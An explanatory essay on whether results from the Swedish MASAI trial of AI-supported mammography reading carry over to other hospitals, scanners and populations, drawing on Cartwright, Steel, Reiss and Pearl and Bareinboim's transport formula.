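# Transporting clinical AI trial results to new hospitals, scanners and populations

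## What does a trial of a clinical AI tool show?

A clinical AI tool is a computer program that uses patient data, such as an X-ray, a heart tracing or a series of blood tests, to produce an estimate that helps doctors or nurses decide on care. Developers usually build one by fitting a statistical model to many past cases with known diagnoses. A model that classifies past cases accurately may still not help patients, so researchers test some tools in randomized trials, which randomly assign patients to care with or without the tool. If the groups' outcomes then differ by more than chance would explain, the tool is the likely cause.

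Every trial of a clinical AI tool takes place in particular hospitals, with their own patients, staff and machines, and other hospitals want to know whether they can expect the same benefit. To *transport* a result is to use what happened in the trial setting to predict what will happen in a different one, the target setting. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has long argued that "it worked there" does not by itself establish "it will work here". Breast cancer screening is a good case for working out what "it worked" means, because Swedish researchers have completed a very large trial of AI in screening, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial.

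### From image to outcome

When a woman attended screening in Malmö during the trial, a radiographer took two X-ray views of each breast on a Senographe Pristina, a mammography device made by GE Healthcare. The images then went to Transpara version 1.7.0, a neural network from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) names both products and reports that the developers trained and tested the software on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. The software uses only the images, not the woman's age or earlier mammograms, according to *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, an Australian study of the same version.

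Suppose her left breast shows a small cluster of calcium specks, and Transpara gives her examination a score of 9.9. The software gives each suspicious region a number up to 98, and the highest number determines the score for the whole examination, which is between 1 and 10, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, an economic study of Transpara.

A *threshold* is the score above which a tool flags a case, and MASAI used several. Examinations at level 10 went to two radiologists and all others to one. From level 8 upwards, the software also marked suspicious spots on the image. Above 9.8, it flagged the examination as "extra high risk", and the radiologists were instructed to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The investigators chose 9.8 based on the spread of scores in their own screening population,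 aiming to flag the top 1%.

The radiologists still decide whether to clear the woman, recall her or take the case to a consensus meeting. They know the score throughout, and they look at the image first without the marks and then with them. Suppose they recall this woman, a biopsy shows a small invasive tumour, and she has surgery earlier than she otherwise would have. If they had judged the specks harmless, she would not have had the earlier surgery, even with the same image and score.

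### Measuring the tool

If 10 of 1,000 women have breast cancer, the *prevalence* of the disease is 1%. A tool that flags 9 of those 10 has a *sensitivity* of 90%. If it also flags 99 of the 990 healthy women, it correctly clears the other 891, so its *specificity* is 90% too. Of the 108 women it flags, only one in twelve has cancer. Lowering the threshold for flagging would catch more cancers but raise more false alarms.

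*Discrimination* is how well the scores rank diseased cases above healthy ones. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, it does not depend on the threshold. Suppose two women with cancer score 9 and 6, and three healthy women score 7, 3 and 1. Of the six possible pairs of one woman with cancer and one healthy woman, the woman with cancer scores higher in five, so discrimination is five sixths, or 0.83. If another make of scanner lowered every score by two points, the ranking would stay the same, but a threshold of 8, which used to catch one of the cancers, would catch neither.

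*Calibration* is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among 100 women to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a 5% risk, about five have cancer. If ten do, the model understates risk, however well it ranks women by risk. Transpara's 1-to-10 score does not give a predicted risk. Its makers set the levels so that roughly a tenth of examinations falls into each, and the literature on the software uses "calibrated" to mean this. Even in this sense, the score was only loosely calibrated in Malmö, where 7.2% of examinations in the first part of the trial were at level 10 and 21.0% were at level 1.

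The ranking still looks strong. Lång and colleagues counted 244 screen-detected cancers in the AI group. Of these, 208 were at level 10 and only six were at levels 1 to 7, which contained three quarters of the examinations. These counts probably overstate how well the software ranks examinations a little, since they include only cancers that radiologists found, and the radiologists knew the AI score when they looked.

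### Measuring the effect

A trial of a clinical AI tool measures the *trial effect*, which is the average difference in outcome between patients cared for with the tool and patients cared for without it. If radiologists find six cancers per 1,000 women with the tool and five per 1,000 without it, the effect is one more cancer found per 1,000. The effect can differ between groups of patients. If the tool added three detections per 1,000 younger women and lost one per 1,000 older women, the average in a trial with equal numbers of each would still be one more per 1,000, but a clinic that screened only older women would do harm by adopting the tool. Age would then be an *effect modifier*, a characteristic on which the size of the effect depends.

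*Internal validity* is whether the reported difference is a true effect among the people in the trial. If staff had steered older women, who are more likely to have cancer, towards the AI group, the trial could have shown six against five even if the tool found nothing extra. *External validity* is whether the effect holds for other people. Six against five could be correct for Malmö and five against five correct for a clinic abroad.

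MASAI's internal validity is good. Of the first 80,160 women who came, 127 declined to take part. The hospital's image archive assigned each examination to a group after the radiographer had taken it, so neither the woman nor the radiographer knew which group she was in. The radiologists did know the group, and they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. The groups differed slightly in who could read the images, because only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone in the AI group, which excluded one of the sixteen.

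### The MASAI results

The trial randomized 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022, half to AI-supported reading and half to the Swedish standard, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Its main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. These tend to have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening, so a good programme has few of them.

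*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström et al., 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, and specificity was 98.5% in both. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson et al., 2025) had already shown that the reading workload fell by 44%, from 109,692 readings to 61,248.

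MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, designed to show that AI-supported reading was not worse than standard reading by more than a fixed margin, set at 20% more interval cancers. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Since the upper limit is below 1.20, AI-supported reading passed, but narrowly. The interval also includes 1, so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the outcome as a 12% reduction, which is a stronger claim than the trial supports. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, quotes the investigators as saying that their study "was not powered to show superiority".

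The margin also reflects a value judgement. Lång and colleagues chose it by weighing interval cancers against radiologists' workload, in a country short of breast radiologists. A programme with radiologists to spare might tolerate at most 10% more interval cancers, and with that margin the same data would not show non-inferiority.

The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The trial calculated sensitivity as the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which gives 338 of 420 in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the control group. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Randomization should have given both groups about the same number of tumours at the start, so most of the extra cancers would probably have gone undetected until the next screening round or later, and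 some might never have caused symptoms. Detecting a cancer that would never have caused symptoms is *overdiagnosis*, which raises measured sensitivity without helping anyone. Hernstrom and colleagues' breakdown is somewhat reassuring, because 53 of the extra cancers were invasive and the AI group had no excess of the lowest-grade in situ cancers (growths that have not spread into surrounding tissue). The trial's outcomes did not include deaths from breast cancer.

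The investigators acknowledge that they ran the trial in one country, with one type of mammography device, one AI system, and moderately to highly experienced radiologists. They also note that they did not record race or ethnicity and followed only one round of screening. In this setting, the gain in sensitivity held across age groups and levels of breast density, which is mild evidence that neither age nor density modifies the effect.

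In Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says she expects the method to have an impact in other countries that screen with mammography. She says starting takes little more than adding software to existing IT systems. Many Swedish regions have already begun. She was more guarded in comments to ecancer, where she asked for continuous monitoring of how AI affects different national and regional programmes.

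### Two things to transport

A hospital that reads the MASAI papers may want to carry over the model's accuracy (how often its flags are right on the hospital's own images) or the trial effect (what would change for the hospital's patients). The 80.5% figure describes radiologists and software working together, though it is easily mistaken for the model's accuracy.

An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Four hospitals each screen 10,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer. The tool flags every cancer the radiologists would have found unaided, plus some they would have missed. In the trial hospital, the radiologists act on half of those additional flags.

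| Hospital | Cancers the tool flags | Cancers radiologists find without it | Missed cancers the tool flags | Extra cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial hospital | 90 | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Stronger radiologists | 90 | 88 | 2 | 1 |
| Radiologists who disregard the flags | 90 | 70 | 20 | 0 |
| Less accurate tool, weaker radiologists | 80 | 50 | 30 | 15 |

The tool has the same sensitivity in the first three hospitals, and its specificity could be identical too. A team that checked only its accuracy would conclude that everything had carried over, yet the benefit falls from ten cancers to one or none. In the last row, the tool is worse but the benefit is larger, because the radiologists had more to gain from it.

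MASAI's design gives some support to this reasoning. Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the risk score in order to influence how they read the images. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew an image was in the low-risk group, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was in the high-risk group. Any effect that works this way depends on the radiologist. The investigators acknowledge this, writing that differences between radiologists will probably matter more than differences in software and image processing.

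The saving in work depends even more directly on local practice. Under standard double reading, 100 examinations take 200 readings. The MASAI procedure takes about 107, because only the examinations at level 10, about seven in 100, are read twice. That would save some 46% of readings, but consensus meetings and a few software failures reduced the saving to 44%. If a clinic where one radiologist reads each image adopted the same procedure, and the software gave the same scores, its readings would rise from 100 to about 107, a 7% increase in workload.

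The same software can also have different jobs in different studies. In the German study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, it was a third reader, in a version that the manufacturer says shares MASAI's algorithm. A hospital can use the study to learn about the model's accuracy on German images, but the study cannot reproduce a saving that came from dropping the second radiologist. The Australian study, which used mammograms from Siemens, Sectra and Hologic devices, likewise provides evidence about accuracy.

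### How narrow the evidence is

When its final results appeared in January 2026, MASAI was the only randomized trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported any, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. Evidence is also limited in other branches of medicine. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026), the newest systematic review, gathered 54 randomized trials of AI in routine care, 40 of which favoured the tool. The trials came from 17 countries, but the United States and China accounted for 25 of them. No two trials tested the same system in the same clinical context, so the review offers no way to compare a tool's effect in one hospital with its effect in another.

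Most of the trials also take place at a single hospital. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues) reviewed 86 randomized trials across specialties. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* (Zah, Grbic and colleagues, 2026) cites that review as finding that 63% took place at a single centre and 92% in a single country. It also examined 84 trials of AI-based digital health tools, not all of them randomized, and 90.5% of those took place in one country.

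Trials under way in early 2024 gave little sign of a quick move to testing across several centres and countries. Andreoletti, Senkalfa and Blasimme, in *Ongoing and planned Randomized Controlled Trials of AI in medicine*, examined 127 trials on the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov in February 2024. Of the 106 whose entries gave the number of centres, 72 had only one, and just ten of the 127 ran in more than one country. Multicentre trials are more common in cardiology. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, a review of 31 randomized trials published up to 2026, found that 58% involved several centres, though 87% took place in a single country.

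The number of centres in a trial can mislead in both directions. MASAI recruited women at four screening sites, but its investigators call it a single-centre trial because one unit in Malmö read all the images. With more than 100,000 women, its averages are precise for that unit. To estimate how the effect varies across radiologists, devices and hospitals, it has only sixteen radiologists who work together, one device and one hospital.

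## Why does "it worked there" not establish "it will work here"?

Cartwright's argument would apply as much to a trial with a thousand radiologists as to this small sample of sixteen in one hospital. She begins with an ideal trial, in which nothing has gone wrong, and works out what it would prove.

*A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness* (Cartwright, 2011), an essay in *The Lancet*, breaks the reasoning behind a randomized controlled trial (RCT) into three premises. The first is that if an outcome is more probable in one group than in another, something must have caused the difference. The second is that, apart from the treatment, the two groups are alike in everything that affects the outcome, which random assignment and blinding help to ensure. The third is that the outcome was more probable in the treated group. If all three are true, the treatment must have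 caused the outcome in some members of that group.

In MASAI, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group. For some women in Malmö, AI-supported reading probably found a cancer that standard reading would have missed. For others, it may have missed a cancer that standard reading would have found, since most examinations in the AI group had one reader instead of two. If younger women tend to benefit and older women tend to be harmed, a faultless trial in a town with many young women could show an increase in cancers found, even though the same procedure would find fewer cancers than standard reading in a town with an older population.

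A hospital that wants to use the result therefore needs further assumptions, some of which Cartwright describes in *Are RCTs the Gold Standard?*. To conclude that the treatment will help any of its patients, the hospital must assume that some of them are of a kind that the treatment helped in the trial, and that the same causes act on them with the same strength. To conclude that the treatment will help on average, the simplest sufficient assumption is that the whole network of causes and the mix of patients are the same in both places. The trial does not test either assumption, so the prediction is doubtful if the similarity between the two hospitals is doubtful, even when the trial result is almost certain.

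Cartwright also points out that many researchers treat evidence inconsistently. They prefer randomized trials to studies that match patients on known characteristics, because nobody can be sure of having matched on everything that matters. But anyone who applies a trial result to another hospital because its patients look similar is relying on the same kind of matching.

### Similarity and repetition

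The standard advice is to apply a trial result wherever the patients and the setting are sufficiently similar. Cartwright, in *Predicting 'It Will Work for Us'*, tests this advice on Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that helped poor families move to better-off neighbourhoods. Researchers who analysed it cautioned that the results applied only to families like those in the study, who lived in high-rise public housing in the mid-1990s, had some interest in moving and were organized enough to apply. They also defended the experiment on the grounds that nobody knew which features of a neighbourhood matter, which implies that nobody knew which similarities to look for. Likewise, a hospital in Lyon differs from the one in Malmö in many ways, and MASAI did not identify which of those differences affect whether its result would hold there.

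*Evidence-Based Policy*, a guide by Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie, gives another reason not to aim for similarity. According to a review on a World Bank blog, they object that a trial average mixes people who gained a lot with people who gained little or lost. A sensible user of the result would deliberately depart from the trial's mix to reach more of those who gain. Cartwright allows one clear exception to her scepticism about similarity, when researchers have good reason to think the trial participants were a representative sample of the target population, but she considers such cases rare.

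A run of positive trials supports a prediction about the next hospital only if the trials come from many varied places and there is a reason to expect this kind of result to carry over. One good measurement of an electron's charge is enough for all electrons because physicists have reason to believe that electrons are alike in this respect, but bird colour generalizes only sometimes. Bertrand Russell imagined a chicken that expects food whenever the farmer appears, until the morning he wrings her neck. More such mornings would not have helped her, but knowing why farmers keep chickens would. Clinical AI lacks even a run of successes, because no two of the 54 trials that Ceccarelli and colleagues gathered tested the same system in the same clinical context.

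### Capacities and support factors

Some results do carry over widely. People rely on magnets to attract iron far from any laboratory, and on the Heimlich manoeuvre to clear the airway of almost anyone who is choking. Cartwright says that such causes have a *capacity*, meaning that across a wide range of circumstances they reliably produce more of the outcome than there would be without them, though how much more depends on what else is present. When a treatment has a capacity, the target setting need not resemble the trial closely. The Heimlich manoeuvre carries over because it depends on bodily structures that nearly everybody shares.

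A cause's capacity to produce an effect is only part of the case for predicting that effect in the target setting. That setting must also contain the *support factors*, the conditions the cause needs to produce its effect, and nothing strong enough to cancel the effect. For example, a magnet will not lift wood or a piece of iron that is too heavy for it.

Cartwright's best-known example is about class size in schools. Trials in Tennessee showed that smaller classes improved reading scores, but when California cut its class sizes almost in half within about a year, scores barely moved. Tennessee had run its programme only in schools with spare rooms and enough qualified teachers. California suddenly needed twice as many rooms and teachers, and accepted worse ones. On the usual account, which Cartwright adopts, smaller classes still helped in California, but the poorer teaching and rooms offset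 the gain.

The same could happen in breast screening. Suppose a hospital copies the MASAI procedure but lets inexperienced radiologists read alone, and then finds fewer cancers than before. The software may have pointed them to several tumours they would otherwise have missed, but they may have missed a larger number that a second reader would have caught. The software would still have its capacity to help radiologists find cancers, even though patients were worse off.

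Capacity claims are also hard to establish. In the *Lancet* essay, Cartwright writes that a few trials cannot establish one alone, and that it generally takes an understanding of why the treatment has the power to produce the outcome. She thinks this understanding is often available, but concedes that there is no explicit method for establishing a capacity claim, even in physics. Not every cause has a capacity. John Stuart Mill thought causes make separate, stable contributions in physics and political economy but not in chemistry, where a compound can behave unlike its ingredients. Cartwright expects many medical and social causes to be like those in chemistry.

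People elsewhere can still learn from a trial even if its average result does not carry over to their hospital. MASAI is enough to refute the claim that removing the second reader from most examinations always reduces detection. If a later trial elsewhere found a fall in detection, that would be useful too, provided someone then worked out which condition present in Malmö was missing at the new site.

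### An effectiveness argument for MASAI

Cartwright and Hardie turn these ideas into an argument with three premises, which the World Bank review sets out. The first is that the policy worked somewhere, so it played a positive causal role there and the support factors were present for at least some people. The second is that the policy can play the same causal role in the new location. The third is that the support factors are present in the new location for at least some people. If all three hold, the policy will help someone there.

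The MASAI trial shows that its procedure worked where it was tested, but a hospital considering it also needs to know whether the procedure would work the same way there. The Tamil Nadu Integrated Nutrition Project in India taught mothers how to feed their children better, and malnutrition fell significantly. A version in Bangladesh achieved little because mothers-in-law controlled the food there. It was wrong to describe what had worked in India as educating the mother, and "educating whoever decides what the child eats" would have been more accurate. Similarly, the radiologists in Malmö who saw the software's marks also took part in the decision to recall. Showing marks to the radiologist might change little in a programme where a separate panel decides from written reports. A clinic that already uses one reader would not get the saving in work either, because it has no second reader to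 remove.

For the third step, the trial's design suggests at least the following support factors, though the trial did not test them one by one.

| What the result relied on in Malmö | What the new hospital would have to establish |
|---|---|
| Images on which the software scores most cancers high, all from one type of device | That the software ranks the hospital's own images about as well |
| Cancers that the software marks and radiologists would otherwise miss | How many such cancers its present way of reading leaves undetected |
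| Radiologists who look again when the software marks a spot, and dismiss its false alarms | How its own radiologists respond to marks and scores |
| Enough radiologists with more than two years' experience to read alone | Whether it has them, and whether they are as good at reading alone |
| A spread of scores that sends about 7% of examinations to two readers | How its own examinations spread across the ten levels |
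| Prompt further tests and treatment after a recall | How long women wait for a biopsy and for surgery |

Statistical training helps only to a limited extent in drawing up such a list. Rothwell (2006), in *Factors That Can Affect the External Validity of Randomised Controlled Trials*, argues that judging whether a result applies elsewhere takes clinical expertise, often including detailed knowledge of how doctors routinely manage the condition. Cartwright and Hardie suggest a pre-mortem, in which planners imagine that the policy has already failed and work out why. A radiographer might say that the clinic's older machine produces grainier images, and a surgeon might say that the operating list is full until spring.

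Even with a complete list, the three steps establish only that the procedure would help at least some women. It could still harm more women than it helps. To decide whether to adopt it, the hospital also needs to know roughly how many women would benefit, how many would be harmed and what the change would cost.

### The extrapolator's circle

Checking the list can make the original trial redundant. Suppose the tool helped patients in Malmö because the software marked a tumour, the radiologist looked again, the woman returned for tests and the surgeon operated earlier. To be confident that the same steps would follow in Lyon, a hospital there might check each one. But if it finds that its own radiologists respond to the marks and recall women whose tumours they would have missed, it has found out directly that the tool works in Lyon.

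Justifying an inference from a trial to a new target may take so much knowledge of the target that the inference becomes redundant. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the *extrapolator's circle* in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). A good method of extrapolation must therefore work with partial knowledge of the target and despite relevant differences between the target and the trial, which nearly always exist.

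Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, shows how fundamental such differences can be. The target may have less of something that strengthens the effect, such as experienced radiologists. Or it may have just as many, but their experience may matter less there. In the worst case, the causal pathway itself is different. In one of his examples, extra tutoring increases the benefit of schooling in one population because it helps pupils review their lessons. In another population, classmates stigmatize the pupils who receive it, which lowers their test results. Adjusting a prediction for the amount of tutoring would then move it in the wrong direction. To rule this out, researchers would have to study how tutoring works in the target, which leads back to the circle.

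Steel's solution is *comparative process tracing*. Researchers work out the mechanism in the setting where they can experiment, then compare the two settings only at the stages where differences are likely, preferably at a late stage through which every effect must pass. His main example is aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes liver cancer in several animal species. Some species are much more susceptible than others because they metabolize it differently. People exposed to aflatoxin also had high rates of liver cancer, but many of them carried hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. Researchers could make progress without tracing every step of human metabolism, because if the process looks the same in humans and animals at a late stage, any earlier differences have not prevented it from getting that far.

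In screening, a different scanner, a different patient population or a misplaced threshold can affect detection only by changing whom the radiologists recall. Comparing recall decisions would therefore be an efficient way to compare Malmö and Lyon.

Khosrowi doubts that the method helps with such predictions. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the poison and developed cancer, and the task was to attribute the cancers to the poison. A hospital that has not yet adopted a tool has no recall decisions made with it, so there is nothing to compare at the bottleneck. Khosrowi is criticizing economists who rely on quantitative observational data, and he suggests that qualitative evidence might fill the gap. The gap is somewhat smaller for software, because Lyon can run the program on stored mammograms without affecting anyone's care and observe the first link of the chain directly. But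 it cannot know how its radiologists would respond to the program's marks until they have seen some.

Reiss (2018), in *Against external validity*, worries more generally that process tracing demands too much knowledge. Biological and social mechanisms are often so complicated that researchers do not understand them even in the setting they have studied, and in medicine, researchers may not understand a treatment's mechanism until long after everyone has accepted that the treatment works. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, likewise warn that both philosophers and proponents of evidence-based medicine overlook difficulties in using mechanisms to extrapolate.

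### Carrying results over by default

Many clinicians would find it excessive to verify every support factor before applying a trial result. They apply results to patients outside the trial every day, and would treat very few people if they had to check first. One school of thought in evidence-based medicine therefore recommends assuming that a result holds elsewhere unless there is a compelling reason to think it does not. Reiss, who rejects this view, attributes it to Post and colleagues (2013) and calls it "simple induction". It works well for some interventions. For example, nobody needs a separate parachute trial for people with fragile bones, because the effect of a parachute is large enough to outweigh any difference between the people who use one.

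Doctors who follow the default usually carry over the relative effect. MASAI's AI group had 0.88 times as many interval cancers as the control group. Doctors at a hospital with 3.0 interval cancers per 1,000 women would multiply by 0.88 and expect 2.64, a reduction of 0.36 per 1,000, compared with 0.21 in Malmö. But the ratio need not stay constant. It depends on the proportions of women whom the procedure helped, harmed or left unaffected, and will generally change if those proportions change. MASAI's ratio is also too uncertain to rely on much even in Malmö, because its confidence interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

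A further objection concerns the phrase "unless there is a compelling reason". Failing to find a difference is good evidence that there is none only if the study would probably have detected one. MASAI used one type of device and did not record race or ethnicity, so it could not have produced evidence that the effect varies by device, race or ethnicity. The absence of such evidence is therefore not a reason to expect the same effect across devices or racial and ethnic groups.

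Reiss poses a dilemma for this default. If any reason for doubt is enough to block the inference, the default never applies, because two hospitals always differ somehow. If only compelling reasons count, the default allows many bad inferences, because people usually have some grounds for doubt but seldom decisive ones. For example, a substance that poisons rats may or may not poison humans, and before anyone has investigated, there is no compelling reason to expect either.

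The default view is easier to defend as a rule for what to do than as a rule for what to believe. A hospital has to do something while it waits for evidence, and standard reading also misses cancers. But then the decision should depend on how bad each mistake would be. If the expected gain from adopting the tool is small, even slight doubt about that gain could make waiting the better choice.

### Starting from the target

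Reiss objects to the notion of external validity itself. He thinks it encourages people to believe that they must first establish a claim in an experiment and then find a way to export it, when their question is about the target. He illustrates the problem with a calculation. Suppose the best direct study of a hospital would be 70% reliable, and the inference from a trial to that hospital is 85% reliable. The trial must then be about 82% reliable to match the direct study, because 0.82 × 0.85 is roughly 0.70. If the inference were only 65% reliable, even a perfect trial would be a worse guide than the direct study.

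Reiss proposes starting with a hypothesis about the target and asking what evidence would support it. Lyon's hypothesis might be that AI-supported reading would help its own radiologists find more cancers without more false alarms. Relevant evidence would include how many tumours they now miss and how the software scores those tumours on the stored images. MASAI would also be evidence, but its randomization would not give it special status. He holds that the hypothesis becomes better justified as researchers rule out the relevant alternatives, for example that the software recognizes only large tumours that the radiologists find anyway.

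This is good advice because it directs attention to facts that a hospital can collect, but the hospital still needs a reason to think that results from one setting bear on another. In Reiss's main example, animal experiments support a claim about cancer in humans only when combined with the background fact that every known human carcinogen adequately tested in animals has caused cancer in at least one species. A hospital would need some comparable regularity about AI tools, such as how often tools that succeeded in one trial also succeeded in another. Cartwright reaches a similar position from a different starting point, recommending a causal model built for the particular case, and both rely mainly on local knowledge.

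### What would an AI tool's capacity be?

A capacity claim about a drug can refer to something in the body. Beta-blockers, for example, dampen the nerve signals that drive the heart and lower its demand for oxygen. *When randomization is not enough*, which discusses beta-blocker trials with conflicting results, treats these physiological effects as stable and argues that whether patients benefit depends on the conditions around them. Doctors can therefore say what the drug does even where it fails to help.

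Transpara has no fixed biological target of this kind. It turns pixel values into a score by a rule learned from past examinations. One could say that it has the capacity to give higher scores to mammograms that show cancer. That capacity is stable only if tumours keep affecting pixel values in much the same way, and how they do so depends partly on the X-ray device, the image processing and the women's breast tissue. One could also say that it has the capacity to help radiologists find cancers, which is closer to what a hospital wants but also depends on the radiologists. Mill's warning about chemistry seems to apply here. A low score might lead one radiologist to skim an image and make no difference to another, in which case the software makes no constant contribution that a hospital could add to its own staff's performance.

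The evidence for either claim is mostly a varied set of successes. The developers used examinations from more than ten countries, and researchers in Australia tested the same version on images from other makes of device. This is closer to counting cases than to understanding why the system works, but it still has some value. Cartwright herself gives aspirin's power to relieve headaches as an example of a fairly stable capacity, and people relied on it for decades before anyone knew how it worked. However, people who took aspirin in different countries had much the same bodies, whereas a hospital can replace its scanners in a weekend.

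Software can be copied exactly, which gives it an advantage over a social programme. Reiss describes a strategy that avoids some of the difficulties of extrapolation by making the target resemble the experiment. Before the American government auctioned radio frequencies in the 1990s, economists tested auction rules in the laboratory, and officials built the real auction around the rules that worked best. California could not copy Tennessee's teachers, but a hospital can install the exact version of Transpara that Malmö used, and the same image file should then receive the same score. This eliminates one source of variation, as long as the hospital does not update the software.

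The rest of the procedure is harder to copy, and for some parts the hospital must first decide what counts as copying. For example, the 9.8 threshold for "extra high risk" was meant to flag the top 1% of examinations in Malmö. If 3% of examinations in Lyon scored above 9.8, the hospital could keep the threshold and flag three times the intended share, or raise it to flag only 1%.

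## When can a trial effect be recalculated for another population?

A hospital with good reason to expect some benefit from a tool still needs to know how large the benefit would be. If it differs from the trial hospital only in its mix of patients, it may be able to calculate the size of the benefit from the trial's results and a description of its own patients.

Statisticians have worked out when such a calculation is valid. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that earlier writers mostly listed "threats", or things that could go wrong, and rarely stated the assumptions under which a result does carry over. They suspect that researchers look prudent when they list threats but invite criticism when they state assumptions. They aim to formulate these assumptions, which they call "licenses to transport".

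### A weighted average

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool finds 0.5 extra cancers per 1,000 women with low breast density and 2.0 per 1,000 women with high density. If 30% of the women in the trial have high density, the trial effect is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.95 extra cancers per 1,000. In a target hospital where 60% have high density and the effect in each group is the same, the overall effect is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 2.0 = 1.4 per 1,000. It is larger only because more of the women have high density.

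The general rule is the *transport formula*. Write D(z) for the trial effect among cases of type z, p′(z) for the share of such cases in the target setting, and D′ for the average effect in the target setting. Then, summing over every type of case,

D′ = Σ D(z) × p′(z)

A patient type can combine several characteristics, such as "high density, aged 50 to 59, first screening". The target hospital supplies only the share of its patients who belong to each type, so it can predict the effect before anyone there has used the tool.

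### Three assumptions

The formula relies on *potential outcomes*. For each patient, Y¹ is the outcome she would have if her doctors used the tool, and Y⁰ is the outcome she would have if they did not. D(z) is the average of Y¹ − Y⁰ among trial patients of type z.

The types must account for every effect modifier that differs between the two settings, so that women of a given type gain as much on average in the target as they did in the trial. In symbols, D′(z) = D(z) for every z. If radiologists in Lyon already find most of the tumours in dense breasts, the figure of 2.0 is wrong there, even though both hospitals measure density.

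The formula also requires *overlap*, meaning that every type of case in the target setting occurred in the trial. If p(z) is the share of type z in the trial, p(z) must be above zero wherever p′(z) is.

Finally, the treatment must be the same in both places. "Using the tool" must mean the same thing in Malmö and Lyon, so that a patient whose doctors use it has the outcome Y¹ in either city.

Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, add that taking part in the trial must not itself change outcomes. For example, radiologists might read scans more carefully when they know researchers will count the cancers they miss. The tutorial describes the assumption about effect modifiers as strong and untestable, since the target hospital has no data on outcomes with the tool. It recommends calculating how much the estimated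 effect would change if the assumption were somewhat wrong.

The requirements are hard to meet together. Defining the types more finely makes it more plausible that each type responds alike in both places, but also more likely that some type in the target never occurred in the trial. At the extreme, the definition could include "screened in Lyon", a characteristic that no woman in Malmö had. Analysts can leave it out only if they believe that location makes no difference once they have accounted for everything else. They must therefore still judge which differences matter when they use the formula.

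### A scanner outside the trial

Suppose the target hospital images every woman on a scanner that the trial did not use. If the scanner might modify the effect, the definition of each type has to include it.

| Type of case | Extra cancers found per 1,000 in the trial | Share in the trial | Share in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low density, trial scanner | 0.5 | 70% | 0% |
| High density, trial scanner | 2.0 | 30% | 0% |
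| Low density, new scanner | No data | 0% | 40% |
| High density, new scanner | No data | 0% | 60% |

The formula is now 0.4 × D(low density, new scanner) + 0.6 × D(high density, new scanner), and the trial provides neither D value. Recruiting another 100,000 women to the same trial would not provide them, because the trial does not use the new scanner. An analyst could still get 1.4 by leaving the scanner out of the formula, but that assumes the scanner makes no difference, and the hospital wanted to find out whether it does.

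Without that assumption, the trial may provide very little information about the tool's effect at the hospital, even if the new scanner images only half the women. Suppose that for the half on the old scanner, the tool leads radiologists to find 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. On the new scanner, 10 in 1,000 women have cancer, and radiologists find seven of the ten without the tool. With it, they could find anywhere from none to all ten, so the effect on that half lies between −7 and +3 per 1,000. For the whole hospital, it lies between −2.8 and +2.2. To narrow that range, the hospital needs evidence about the scanner from outside the trial.

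### Selection diagrams

A recorded characteristic can differ between two hospitals for different reasons, and the right calculation depends on the reason. In the invented example, 60% of the target hospital's records are marked "high density". If its women have denser breasts and both hospitals grade density accurately, the predicted effect is 1.4. But if the women are like those in the trial and the target's radiologists grade more breasts as dense, the effect should stay at 0.95. The percentages alone don't show which case applies. Pearl and Bareinboim make the same point with an example in which language skills stand in for age, and conclude that transport depends on causes as well as statistics.

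They therefore ask researchers to draw a *selection diagram*, in which arrows run from causes to effects and small squares mark the places where two populations may differ. For AI-supported screening, the diagram could have six labels:

- "Patient", which covers age, breast density and any tumour, has arrows to "image" and "cancer found".
- "Image" has arrows to "score" and "recall decision", because both the software and the radiologist examine it.
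- "Score" and "reading method" (with or without the tool) have arrows to "recall decision".
- "Recall decision" has an arrow to "cancer found".

A square with an arrow to "patient" means the hospitals may have different patients. A square at "image" means the same breast may produce different images, and one at "recall decision" means radiologists may respond differently to the same image and score. Omitting a square is also an assumption. For example, leaving "score" without one means assuming that both hospitals run the same software version.

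Measuring certain characteristics is enough, roughly, if they block every route in the diagram by which a square could influence the outcome. If the only square is at "patient", and the patients differ only in density, measuring density blocks the route and the transport formula applies.

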